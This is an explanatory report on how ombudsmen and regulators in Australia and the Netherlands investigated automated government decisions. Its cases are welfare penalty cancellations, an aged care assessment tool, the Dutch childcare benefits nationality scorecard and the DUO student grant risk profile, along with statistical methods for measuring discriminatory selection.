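DEWR tested its software against its business rules before each release. Such a test cannot reveal a step that the rules leave out. The Ombudsman's guidance recommends starting from the legislation instead, and investigators found no assurance that DEWR's tests did so.

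Comparing a system with a statute has the opposite weakness, because it can miss programming errors in a process that looks correct on paper. DEWR identified five such errors in the framework's software. The first two kept 1,165 people in the penalty zone for too long. The repairs then caused a third, which wrongly penalised another 73 people. A separate review by the consultancy Deloitte, completed in June 2025, found the system increasingly unstable and could give no assurance about the decisions it produced. The Ombudsman cited that review on the condition of the software and concentrated on the law.

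Outside lawyers, not the Ombudsman, discovered the missing step in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to request formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. Its staff didn't brief the Ombudsman's office until late November. The Ombudsman thought it unclear whether DEWR should have stopped the cancellations at the first warning, but found that it should have acted quickly once it had the draft advice. By waiting, DEWR left benefit recipients to bear the risk that the cancellations were illegal.

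The investigation shows that the method can document a known fault well enough for the agencies to accept the findings. It is much weaker evidence that the office could find a fault an agency was hiding, because DEWR had already reported this one.

In DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025), the secretary accepted all the recommendations, including one not to resume the cancellations until the process complied with the law. Services Australia accepted the five that applied to it.

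The Commonwealth Ombudsman published a second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), in December. By the start of that month, 604 people had received a total of $872,963.80 in compensation, an average of about $1,445 each. The office found this approach to compensation unfair because people who wanted to claim further losses had to find old records to remedy the government's mistake.

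It also found that 46% of the affected people were First Nations Australians, who made up an average of 16% of the employment service's users over roughly the same period. The step was missing for everyone who reached the last penalty, so its absence probably doesn't explain this difference. Earlier decisions about who got demerits and who entered the penalty zone are more likely causes. Private employment companies make many of those decisions, and the Ombudsman found that reviewers overturned a high proportion of them.

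The 964 people may be a small share of those affected. The second report mentions concerns about another cancellation power and cites a Guardian analysis that puts illegal cancellations under the wider system at more than 300,000. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025) accepted the second set of recommendations too. According to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026), the government announced $44 million to fix the framework, largely for human decision-makers. More staff will help only if the new process requires them to consider the question that the old one skipped.

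### A visa cancelled because of an incomplete record

A single complaint can reveal a fault that comparing the law with the system's design would miss. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (September 2025) concerns a foreign citizen it calls Mr D. The Department of Home Affairs had refused him a protection visa, and he challenged the refusal in the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. One division of the tribunal ruled in his favour and sent the application back to the department.

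Three months later another division dealt with his wife's application and noted that it had no jurisdiction over Mr D's, because the first division had already decided it. The department recorded the lack of jurisdiction but not the reason. Mr D had applied for review properly and won, but the department's software then cancelled his bridging visa, the temporary visa he held in the meantime, under a regulation for people who had not applied properly.

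The error was in what the department had recorded, so the regulation and the program could both have been sound. Investigators found the error by tracing one case from the tribunal's decisions through the department's records to the cancellation.

Mr D's lawyer then sent the department the tribunal's decision and asked for a new visa, but officials told Mr D to apply again. They rejected his first application on grounds that were factually and legally wrong. They rejected the second because nobody had revoked the cancellation, which was true only because the department had not looked at its own records. The department also told him that a decision could not be reviewed once made. His third application succeeded, but by then his employer had suspended him and the family had gone without income for more than two months.

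The department agreed to all six recommendations, which included apologies, information about compensation, and reviews of how it records tribunal decisions and whether its automated process has enough safeguards. They did not include a search for other people who had lost visas in the same way. This is a serious omission, because software that misreads one incomplete record will misread every other record with the same entry.

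### The aged care assessment tool

The Integrated Assessment Tool helps decide how much government-funded care an older Australian receives. An assessor enters information about the person into a digital application. One algorithm then assigns a funding level, and another sets the person's priority for the home-care programme, Support at Home. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the funding algorithm as "rules-based", so in principle an outsider with the full rules could repeat the calculation.

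The tool attracted hundreds of complaints after its introduction in November 2025, and in April 2026 organisations disagreed about what the Ombudsman was investigating. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that the office was looking into the complaints but not directly into the algorithm. MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, welcomed the investigation in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) but warned that it might miss the central issue. A week later, the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) described an investigation into the "use" of the tool.

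The Ombudsman's report, released on 26 October, went well beyond individual complaints. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the office found the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing had administered the assessment system unreasonably. But the critics had identified a real gap, because the office did not test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong one.

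In aged care, the law gives assessors no authority to replace the tool's decision, even if they consider it clinically inappropriate. Looking for a missing legal step, such as the judgement that agencies left out under the Targeted Compliance Framework, could not have settled this case. The Ombudsman therefore recommended new legislation that would let officials replace a result that was clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests.

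The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower procedure for complex cases. An agency has much more room to disagree with a watchdog's finding that it acted unreasonably than with a finding that it broke the law. The government, however, expects to introduce a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027.

According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman also found that the department had not met two of the royal commission's recommendations. The first was that people affected by an automated decision should be able to understand it, challenge it and read the rules behind it. The second was the proposal for an independent auditor of such decisions. Criticising the department for the second seems a little harsh, since one department could hardly set up an auditor for the whole government.

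The criticism about openness is fair. The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box", and publishing its rules would make it much more transparent. The department released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the report. The Ombudsman welcomed this, but it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a person's result.

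The department defended the tool by citing 22,000 live trials of its questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Even a large trial may show only that assessors can use the questions, not that the final algorithm gives a frail person enough care.

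### What a clinical test would need

The Ombudsman could have taken a random sample of recent assessments made with the current version of the tool and had independent clinicians reassess the same people without knowing the tool's results. With about 400 people, the office could have estimated the rate of disagreement between the clinicians and the tool to within roughly five percentage points. It would have needed a larger sample to make a similarly precise estimate for people with a rare condition such as motor neurone disease.

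At least two clinicians should see each person. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that experts disagree even with well-developed tools. If two clinicians choose different funding levels for a third of the people they see, a similar rate of disagreement with the algorithm would not prove that the algorithm was worse.

The clinicians would also have to work with the same funding levels as the tool. The department argues that money is limited and that a standard method shares it consistently. Clinicians without a budget might recommend more care for nearly everyone, which would be a criticism of the budget as much as of the algorithm. In a fairer comparison, the clinicians would also rank people by need, and their ranking would be compared with the tool's.

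Open Forum adds that the tool combines 11 separate assessment instruments, each with its own error rate. If each instrument were right for 95% of people and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only about 57% of people (0.95¹¹). The danger is somewhat smaller than this figure suggests, because one wrong component need not change the funding level. Still, errors can accumulate across the instruments, so validating each one separately doesn't validate the whole tool.

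Even clinicians who agree with each other can be wrong, so the test should follow people for several months and record the services they needed, their falls and their hospital admissions. Open Forum found no studies of how well the combined assessment predicts the services people use or what happens to them. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool, waiting times, charges and rising prices among the reasons the programme too often speeds up people's decline, but only a follow-up study could separate these causes.

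The office would have to find the money for the clinicians and get access to the people in the sample, but it would not have to employ the clinicians itself. The government has announced an independent review of the funding and priority mechanisms, due to report in the first half of 2027. That review would be a good opportunity for such a test.

### Finding systems before people complain

All three investigations began because somebody had noticed a problem. Someone who lost a payment under the Targeted Compliance Framework would have had little reason to complain about the missing step unless they knew that one word in the law had changed. To find such faults earlier, an ombudsman has to know which systems exist.

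In 2021 the New South Wales Ombudsman, who oversees that state's public bodies, published a report on the legal requirements for automated decisions, after complaints about software that the state's debt collector used to take money from people's bank accounts. The office's survey of public bodies, published in 2024, found 275 automated systems. Doing the legal work first was sensible because it helped the office decide what to ask about in the survey.

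A survey depends on agencies recognising and reporting their own systems, and an entry on a list doesn't show whether a system is lawful. But a lawyer could use the list for a quick first check, asking of each of the 275 systems whether the underlying statute contains a discretion and, if so, who exercises it. The office could then spend its limited time on the systems for which nobody had a convincing answer.

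The European Ombudsman also had inquiries about AI in autumn 2026. That office deals with the EU's own institutions, so it can ask how they use or supervise AI but cannot investigate a company that sells it.

### Legislating on automated decisions

In 2026 the Australian government moved to legislate on automated decisions in general, having worked on a common approach since the royal commission. Unfortunately, that work delayed safeguards relevant to the Targeted Compliance Framework. The 2022 amendments required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on matters such as natural justice, bias and privacy for people using digital employment services. DEWR drafted the rules and consulted on them, but after the royal commission reported in July 2023, the secretary postponed issuing them to avoid conflict with whatever the government decided for all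 agencies.

When the Ombudsman reported in August 2025, there was still no such framework. The office argued that the secretary could have issued one and revised it later. This seems right, since imperfect rules would have given people some protection during the three years they had none. DEWR accepted the recommendation to issue the framework.

General legislation could make agencies publish their rules and explain their decisions, which would help with tools like the one in aged care. It would do less about failures like the one DEWR reported, where the law already required a judgement and the agencies did not realise that their process left it out. To catch such failures, somebody has to compare the system with the statute whenever either changes.

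Aged care also needs its own amendment if assessors are to overrule the tool. A Senate committee's interim report called for such a change immediately, according to Yesil (2026, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*). Under a general duty to explain automated decisions, an older person would learn why the tool had set their funding level, but the assessor still could not change it.

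## Reconstructing a system from files and databases in the Dutch childcare benefits case

Australia's Ombudsman learned how automated systems worked mostly by asking the agencies that ran them. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, also began by asking the tax administration in 2017, but received a false answer. The authority needed another three years to work out how officials had used the nationality of parents who claimed childcare benefit. It did so from scorecards, search forms, spreadsheets and interviews.

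### The benefit and the model

The Dutch state pays childcare benefit in advance, often before anyone has checked the claim, and recovers the money if it later decides the parents were not entitled to it. From 2011 politicians wanted a tougher line on fraud, especially after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands to claim benefits in their names. The tax administration, which pays the benefit, often demanded a full year's benefit back because of a small error. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this practice until 2019. J.J.M. Uijlenbroek, a former head of the tax administration, acknowledged in a statement to parliament (*Schriftelijke verklaring van J.J.M. Uijlenbroek*, 2020) that some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros and that the demands drove families into poverty.

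From 2013 the tax administration also used a risk-scoring model, the "risk classification model", to choose which claims staff should check before payment. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the investigation report of July 2020, describes the process:

1. The tax administration trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect claims.
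2. Training produced a scorecard, which assigned points to a few dozen characteristics, such as the number of children and the distance between home and childcare.
3. Each month the model used the scorecard to give every new or changed claim a risk score between 0 and 1.
4. Staff checked the 100 claims with the highest scores by hand.

The tax administration also described the last step slightly differently, saying that staff in principle checked every claim that scored above 0.8 and then the highest-scoring claims below that. The two descriptions are consistent only if fewer than 100 claims a month scored above 0.8.

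When the model selected a claim, the parent usually received a letter asking for evidence and might have to wait for the money. The caseworker could not see why the model had selected the claim, so could not notice that nationality had contributed to the selection.

The scorecard included whether the parent had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the score, regardless of which other nationality the parent held. Someone with both Dutch and Turkish nationality counted as Dutch, so a second nationality did not affect the score. This nearly sent the investigation in the wrong direction, because the tip that started it was mainly about dual nationality.

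### From a tip to a database screen

In April 2017 an informant told the authority that the tax administration was recording the second nationalities of Dutch parents in Excel files. The informant also suspected that the administration checked foreign parents more often. The authority opened an investigation on its own initiative, and in July it received a similar tip.

That month the authority also received the tax administration's answer. The director-general wrote on 18 July, incorrectly on both points, that the administration held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch claimants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks.

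The authority discovered the contradiction with indirect help from the National Ombudsman, who had opened an inquiry into the tax administration's risk profiles in February 2018. The tax administration sent the Ombudsman papers about the profiles, and the authority asked for the same papers. They showed that the benefits system still contained second nationalities copied from the population register before 2014. The Ombudsman abandoned the inquiry that December.

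The papers also included an assurance that a second nationality or a migration background was no reason for selection. This was accurate, but a reader could easily have concluded that nationality played no part. In fact, the model had an indicator for Dutch nationality until October 2018.

On 25 April 2019 investigators went to the tax administration's benefits office in Utrecht. They demanded documents, interviewed the director of benefits along with current and former staff, and looked at the computer systems. The director admitted that the statements from 2017 had been incorrect or incomplete. The investigators saw on a screen that the system listed a person as both Dutch and Turkish.

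After what they found in Utrecht, the investigators also widened their scope to every use of claimants' nationality. The statement of purpose they handed over during the visit focused on second nationality, including its use in automated decisions and profiling. If they had kept to it, they could have correctly reported that the model did not use second nationality, and missed that it penalised people who weren't Dutch.

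Written answers still came slowly. The authority sent questions on 8 July 2019 and extended the deadline three times at the tax administration's request. After more than two months without an answer, it issued a formal demand with legal force on 13 September. The ministry answered a week later and apologised for the delay (Ministerie van Financiën, *uw inlichtingenverzoek inzake Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*, 2019).

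In all, the authority made four written demands for information and documents. It also got information from the government's internal audit service, which had separately concluded that the model used nationality. In January 2020 investigators made another visit, this time to The Hague, where they interviewed the director again and found that some second nationalities were still in the system.

When the authority presented its report, its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, complained that the tax administration had misled the authority several times and had not always told the truth straight away (quoted in Nextens, *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*). In written questions to the government, the member of parliament Pieter Omtzigt accused the tax administration of barefaced lying (*Vragen van het lid Omtzigt (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, Omtzigt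 and Van Huffelen, 2020). The authority called the 2017 statements incorrect but did not establish whether the director-general knew they were incorrect.

Besides causing delay, the false answer may have prolonged the model's use of nationality, which continued for about 15 months after July 2017. The tax administration bears most of the blame, but the authority was also slow to check. By the end of July 2017, the authority had two tips that contradicted the director-general's letter. Investigators could have disproved half of the letter by looking up a few dual nationals in the benefits system, but they did not do so for nearly two years.

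### What took technical skill

The authority reached its main conclusions mostly by obtaining the right records and comparing them. It did not rely on source code, and it reached these conclusions years before it set up a specialist unit for algorithms.

| What the authority established | Main evidence | What this required |
|---|---|---|
| The system still held second nationalities of Dutch citizens | Papers sent to the Ombudsman, the director's statement, a record on a screen | Comparing official answers and looking up a person |
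| Not being Dutch raised the risk score | Eight scorecards, training results, written answers, the director's statement | Knowing what files a trained model leaves behind and being able to read them |
| A second nationality did not affect the score | Scorecards and training results | The same knowledge |
| Officials used nationality when looking for organised fraud | Search forms, spreadsheets, internal summaries, emails, interviews | Mostly careful reading, with some knowledge of databases |
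| These uses were unnecessary, and some were discriminatory | The facts above and the relevant laws | Legal analysis |

The investigators' most technical evidence was a set of eight scorecards covering March 2016 to April 2019. The two most recent, from October 2018 and April 2019, contained no nationality indicator, because the tax administration had found during training that it no longer helped to predict errors. The investigators were right to ask for old scorecards, because inspecting only the model in use on the day of the Utrecht visit would not have revealed the earlier use of nationality.

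A scorecard can also be hard to interpret without its owner's help. The report's extract from the May 2018 scorecard doesn't define the two values in the nationality field. One was worth 8 points, as was a missing or unknown nationality, and the other was worth −1. The director explained that not being Dutch increased the risk, but was never enough on its own to produce a high score.

The spreadsheets also had misleading column headings, "Nationality1" and "Nationality2". The tax administration explained that the numbers in the headings had no meaning, and that the second column could be filled while the first was empty. The investigators checked the spreadsheets and found that this often happened. Counting every entry in "Nationality2" as a second nationality would therefore have produced too many dual nationals.

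Missing records limited what the authority could establish, however skilled its investigators were. The tax administration said the model had used nationality since 2013, but it had not documented the model's training before March 2016, so the authority confirmed the practice only from that month. An employee had also deleted the results of searches by nationality, citing privacy rules. One result survived in a colleague's files and showed what such a search produced, but the authority could not determine how often officials had run these searches or when they had stopped.

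### Three breaches of privacy law

The authority found that the tax administration had broken privacy law by storing second nationalities, using nationality in the model, and using nationality to look for organised fraud. None of these practices was necessary for the tax administration's work, so it had no legal basis for them.

The storage affected by far the most people. Dutch parents meet the nationality condition for childcare benefit, so any other nationality they hold is irrelevant. In 2012, the authority's predecessor advised against recording it, and in January 2014 the population register stopped doing so for Dutch citizens. But the benefits system kept its existing copies. It still registered 1.4 million people as dual nationals on 25 May 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect.

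The system held data on the whole population, including people who had never claimed a benefit, so the 1.4 million figure is not the number of parents who suffered discrimination. The tax administration could not work out how many of the 1.4 million were Dutch claimants of childcare benefit. In January 2020, 110,000 Dutch citizens still had a second nationality on file, and 3,400 of them had claimed childcare benefit. The tax administration removed the last entries that June.

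The authority considered the model's use of nationality discriminatory and unnecessary. Foreign parents can receive the benefit if they live in the country lawfully, yet a German registered with a Dutch municipality and a Ghanaian with a valid residence permit both got a higher score than a Dutch parent. The authority argued that a better indicator would have combined nationality with registration or residence status to reflect whether the person was entitled to the benefit.

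The tax administration had to justify treating people differently because of their nationality and failed to do so, although a defender of the model could argue that it was meant to predict every kind of error, including errors unrelated to residence. The minister of finance later conceded that the indicator had no proper objective basis. It was added to the model because of what officials had found in earlier checks, and those findings may partly have reflected whom they had chosen to check.

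Officials also used nationality to look for organised fraud. In July 2013 they ordered a monthly overview of claimants by nationality to spot sudden increases. When they received a tip about a childcare provider, they looked up the nationalities of the parents involved, because they thought a group with a shared background might point to organised fraud. Nationality was a standard field in these searches and appeared in all 213 that they ran between 25 May 2018 and 14 February 2019.

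In two cases from 2014, officials searched for everyone of one nationality who had claimed the benefit in a certain period. One search, run after two identity numbers from an old fraud case became active again, returned 363 Bulgarians. The other returned 6,047 Ghanaians, although the tip behind it concerned only 120 to 150 people with false tax deductions for donations. In their summary, the officials found no clear link between nationality and abuse and considered location a more likely explanation. The authority never learned why the officials had searched for all Ghanaians.

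The authority judged all these practices discriminatory. The evidence of disadvantage is strong for the Ghanaians, whom officials singled out for an extra check because of their nationality, but weaker for the routine searches after a tip. The authority read the minutes of meetings from March 2018 to April 2019 where officials decided what to do next, and found no sign that nationality had influenced their decisions. That may show that the data were useless, which supports the finding that officials didn't need them, but it also makes the harm harder to demonstrate.

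### Fines after four and a half years

In November 2021 the authority fined the minister of finance €2.75 million. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) divides this into €750,000 for the storage and €1 million each for the model and the fraud searches. The authority's policy set a normal maximum of €750,000 for each breach, but the authority moved the two discriminatory practices into a higher category. It also counted the tax administration's incorrect statements and late answers against the minister.

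This fine came four years and seven months after the first tip. The tax administration took two years to correct its false statements, the authority took another 15 months to finish its report, and the fine followed 16 months after that. Obstruction accounts for much of the delay before the report but little of the delay after it, since the minister accepted the findings in September 2020.

In June 2020 the authority learned of another search that included nationality, and it knew that other parts of the tax administration might have similar problems. It chose to publish rather than extend the investigation. This was sensible because the tax administration could have gone on disclosing new practices for years.

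In April 2022 the authority fined the minister again, this time €3.7 million, for the tax administration's blacklist of possible fraudsters. Both fines moved money within the state, so their main effect was probably to establish publicly that the government had broken the law.

### Why complaints revealed the harm but not the model

The National Ombudsman had exposed the suffering well before the authority published anything. The 2017 report *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play") drew on complaints and concluded that the tax administration had been disproportionately harsh on parents. It covered 232 families whose benefit the tax administration had stopped while it investigated the childminding agency they had all used for fraud.

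These parents knew that their payments had stopped, what evidence they had sent in and how much money the tax administration wanted back, but they could not know whether a computer had given them a score. Wolfsen agreed under oath before a parliamentary inquiry that people often don't know when the government uses their data to combat benefit fraud (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor*, 2023). Even a caseworker willing to explain the check could not have told a parent about the nationality indicator, because caseworkers couldn't see it either.

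Discrimination by a scoring model is also invisible in a single case. A foreign parent might have had a high score because of the distance to the childcare centre, and a Dutch parent might have had a high score too. Seeing the pattern requires either the scorecard or data on many parents.

Many of the worst cases had little to do with the model. Officials investigating organised fraud usually started from a tip about a childcare provider. The tax administration told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that these officials did not use the model to choose cases, although they sometimes looked up the parents' scores afterwards. Uijlenbroek placed the parents' problems mainly between 2010 and 2015, while the model only came into use in 2013. If staff checked 100 claims a month, the model selected roughly 3,100 claims across all nationalities during the 31 months for which the authority confirmed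 that the indicator was in use. More than half a million households a year received the benefit in that period.

When it set the fines, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens linked the use of nationality to the wider scandal, arguing that this use had increased parents' risk of being falsely accused of fraud. This is plausible, but the authority did not trace any family's ruinous debt to a high score. A complete account of the scandal also has to include the strict law, the pursuit of whole groups of parents and the refusal to correct mistakes, all of which could have harmed parents without a scoring model.

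Parliament focused on these other causes. In November 2020 a parliamentary committee questioned officials and ministers under oath. Its December report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), criticised the government, parliament itself and the administrative courts. The government resigned in January 2021. The committee was well placed to establish political responsibility, but its hearings could not replace the authority's work on the scorecards.

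Amnesty International also reconstructed the model in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), relying heavily on the authority's findings. Amnesty concluded that the tax administration had engaged in racial profiling. The authority had found discrimination by nationality but not by race, because it could not show that officials had intended to distinguish people by ethnic origin or could have foreseen that they would.

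The authority's caution about the model is understandable, because the indicator treated a Dutch citizen of Turkish descent like any other Dutch citizen and raised the score of a Belgian. Its caution is much harder to accept for the search for Ghanaians, which also covered people with both Ghanaian and Dutch nationality. Picking out Dutch citizens because they are also Ghanaian comes very close to selecting them by origin.

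The authority's report does not give selection rates for Dutch and foreign parents. The authority could find discrimination without them because the scorecard showed that the model treated the two groups differently, and the tax administration could not justify the difference. But the scorecard alone could not show how many foreign parents were checked because of their nationality, or whether other characteristics, such as the distance to childcare, also disadvantaged some ethnic groups. Answering those questions would have required a statistical comparison like the one investigators later made for checks on Dutch student grants.

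## Measuring whom an algorithm singles out

The Dutch childcare benefits model had a field for nationality, so investigators could find unequal treatment by reading a scorecard. Many scoring systems have no such field and still select one group far more often than another. To detect this, investigators have to compare the groups' selection rates and hit rates.

### Selection rates and hit rates

Suppose a benefits agency has 10,000 clients in group A and 10,000 in group B, and checks some of them for errors. The numbers are invented.

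| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Checks | 1,000 | 300 |
| Confirmed errors | 100 | 60 |
| Selection rate | 10% | 3% |
| Hit rate | 10% | 20% |
| Checks that found nothing | 900 | 240 |

Clients in group A are more than three times as likely to face a check, but those checks are half as likely to find an error. This suggests that the agency checks them on weaker grounds.

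That isn't proof, because a hit rate is an average over strong and weak suspicions. Suppose officials check everyone whose chance of an error is at least 10%, and that 1,000 people in group A have a chance of exactly 10%, 300 people in group B have a chance of 20%, and everyone else falls below the threshold. The agency would then get the results in the table by applying the same rule to both groups.

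The confirmed errors are more misleading still. Group A accounts for 100 of the 160, so an official who read only the case files would conclude that group A makes more errors. But the agency never checked 9,000 people in group A and 9,700 in group B, and it chose the others because they looked suspicious, so only a random sample would show the true error rates. Here are two results that a large one might give:

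| Error rate in the random sample | Estimated errors in each group | Share of those errors that the targeted checks found |
|---|---|---|
| 2% in both groups | A: 200, B: 200 | A: 50%, B: 30% |
| 4% in A, 1% in B | A: 400, B: 100 | A: 25%, B: 60% |

The targeted checks look the same whether both groups have an error rate of 2% or group A's rate is 4% and the other group's is 1%. In the first case, group A faces extra checks without making more errors. In the second, the agency misses most of group A's errors despite checking that group more often.

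### How DUO scored students

Dutch students receive a larger grant if they live away from their parents, and some claimed it while living at home. From 2012 to June 2023 DUO, the agency that pays student grants, gave every recipient of the larger grant a risk score to help decide whose home to visit. The score depended on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, give the formula:

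risk score = R1 × (R2 + R3)

R1 depends on education and ranges from 1.2 for the most basic vocational courses to 0.8 for university. R2 comes from a table that combines age and distance. R3 adds as many as 30 points for certain discrepancies in the student's recorded age.

Leaving R3 aside, an 18-year-old on a basic vocational course who lived 500 metres from their parents scored 1.2 × 100 = 120, while a 22-year-old university student who lived 100 kilometres away scored 0.8 × 15 = 12. DUO treated scores of 60 or more as high risk. Education alone could determine whether a student was classed as high risk, since a 21-year-old living three kilometres from their parents scored 78 on a basic vocational course and 52 at university.

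Officials went through the list for each region in order of score and chose by hand whom to check. An outside firm then visited the address or questioned neighbours, and DUO decided whether to recover money and impose a fine.

The criteria came largely from staff experience and common sense. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) traces the criteria to workshops in 2010 and their weights to data on 934 students. No surviving documents explain how officials put together the comparison group in those data, so the weights may partly reflect whom inspectors already suspected.

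Publishing a profile's criteria does little to reveal bias unless someone applies them to the population and counts whom they select. DUO's criteria had appeared in letters to parliament and court judgments since 2012, yet Algorithm Audit found no sign that members of parliament, government auditors, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO about bias in them. In 2019, after the childcare benefits scandal, DUO examined whether its profile discriminated directly and correctly concluded that it did not, but it apparently never examined indirect effects.

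Some officials did have a reason to measure who was being selected. According to PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), a document from February 2010 recorded that the selection mainly picked out vocational students with surnames that didn't sound Dutch. The officials developing the profile neither investigated this nor changed the criteria.

### Measuring origin without records of origin

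In 2023 journalists asked lawyers about the students they had defended against DUO. Of 376 students, 367 had a migration background. This was a good reason to investigate, but it was not a selection rate, because it covered only accused students who had found one of these lawyers.

DUO stopped using the profile and hired Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias. The education ministry separately hired the consultancy PwC. DUO had no data on students' origins, which was a problem for both investigators.

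As a substitute, PwC compared students from neighbourhoods where many residents had a migration background with students from other neighbourhoods. It applied the "80% rule", an American rule of thumb from 1978, under which a selection process is suspect if the majority's chance of selection is less than 80% of the minority's. (In the invented example, it is 30%.) PwC found that the first group's share grew at every stage of selection, and that manual selection consistently broke the rule.

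Algorithm Audit considered neighbourhood figures too unreliable and left the question open in its first report. DUO's own data also caused problems, because its staff had supplied records from the wrong years. When this emerged in February 2024, Algorithm Audit had to correct an earlier version of its analysis.

The national statistics office, Statistics Netherlands, received DUO's records and linked them to its own data on where residents and their parents were born. It returned only totals for groups of students, rounded to the nearest ten, so DUO and Algorithm Audit never saw any individual's origin. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) covers more than 300,000 grant recipients, including all 248,649 who received the grant on 1 February 2014. Of the 2014 recipients, 22% had been born outside Europe or had a parent who was, while about 72% were of Dutch origin.

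| 2014 outcome | Rate for students of non-European origin, relative to Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| High-risk score | 2.0 times |
| Selection by hand for a home visit | 6.2 times |
| Selection by hand, high-risk students only | 5.5 times |
| Selection by hand, low-risk students only | 1.8 times |
| Home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 times |

These figures have no sampling error, because they cover everyone who received the grant on that date. But they may understate the disparity, because students whose grandparents were immigrants count as Dutch, even though officials could see their surnames on the lists.

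Under the profile, students of non-European origin were twice as likely to get a high-risk score, mainly because they more often took vocational courses and lived near their parents. But most of the disparity arose when officials chose whom to visit. If they had selected high-risk students at one rate and low-risk students at another, regardless of origin, the overall disparity could not have exceeded 2.0. Some of the disparity above 2.0 may still come from the profile, since officials started with the highest scores and "high risk" covered scores from 60 to 180.

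Their instructions added to the disparity. Officials skipped student houses, where according to PwC relatively few students with a migration background live, and looked for students registered with relatives or close to their parents. The risk score already included distance from the parents, so this counted it twice. Students with the same postcode as their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit. Algorithm Audit found no evidence of deliberate discrimination, though it did not investigate how the disparity in the manual selection arose.

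### What the hit rates left open

The invented example had a lower hit rate in the group that officials checked more, but DUO's figures suggest the opposite. Officials selected students of non-European origin 6.2 times as often, but visits that found no misuse were only 3.0 times as common among them. Unless many of the planned visits never took place, visits to these students were more likely to find misuse.

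Misuse may really have been more common among the students whom officials selected from this group, or DUO may have been quicker to accept thin evidence against them. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that DUO sometimes took the grant away on the basis of a few conversations with neighbours, and that it lost one in four of the cases students brought to court. However, formal objections to DUO succeeded equally often whatever the student's origin, which is weak evidence against the second explanation. Algorithm Audit could not examine the visits.

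Random samples could have shown how common misuse was in each group, but the ones DUO took were too small. In 2014 it checked 387 randomly chosen students and found misuse in 3.6% of cases, or about 14 students. In 2017 it checked 293 and found misuse in 3.8%, or about 11 students. Only about 85 of the 387 would have been of non-European origin, so a difference of two or three cases could have doubled or halved the rate for that group.

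DUO would have needed about 750 students from each group, or about 3,400 in a simple random sample, to have a good chance of detecting a difference between rates of 3% and 6%. Its samples were large enough for what it had designed them to measure, which was how well its checks worked overall and how much misuse they missed.

### Searching for a disadvantaged group without data on origin

Most agencies cannot expect a statistics office to link their records, and privacy law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity. Holstege and colleagues therefore tested a tool that looks for disadvantaged groups without such data. It works as follows:

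1. Put all students in one group and record whether each has a high-risk score.
2. Take the group in which this outcome varies most and split it in two, putting students with similar characteristics together.
3. Keep the split if both new groups are large enough and at least one has a high-risk rate no lower than the original group's.
4. Repeat until no further split qualifies.
5. Test whether the differences between the groups also appear in data that the tool has not yet used.

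The last step is needed because the tool searches for large differences, and a search through enough groups will turn up some by chance. The researchers set aside 20% of the students for this test and applied a stricter threshold because they compared several groups.

For 2014 the tool divided 214,599 students into three groups, with high-risk rates of 3%, 19% and 50%. Students in the group with the 50% rate mostly took vocational courses and lived close to their parents. The researchers then used the totals from Statistics Netherlands to estimate that 10%, 17% and 41% of the students in the three groups, respectively, were of non-European origin.

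This success is weaker than it looks. The tool sorted students by education, age and distance, the same three characteristics that produce the score, so its results largely reproduced DUO's formula. The scoring table already showed that vocational students living near their parents got high scores. The statistics office, not the tool, supplied the connection with origin. The researchers also did not apply the tool to the manual selection, where the disparity was greatest.

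The tool should be more useful for a complicated model whose workings an investigator cannot read, especially if the data include characteristics the model doesn't use. Even then, it can only suggest which groups to investigate. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that human experts must decide whether a difference amounts to discrimination.

### The ruling and the repayments

PwC's neighbourhood figures led the government to apologise for indirect discrimination on 1 March 2024, more than two months before the data on origin arrived. On 11 November, the data protection authority found that DUO had distinguished between students without an objective justification for its criteria and so had no valid legal basis for processing their data, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. About 21,500 students had faced checks between 2013 and 2022. The authority also criticised DUO for never evaluating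 how the algorithm worked, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024).

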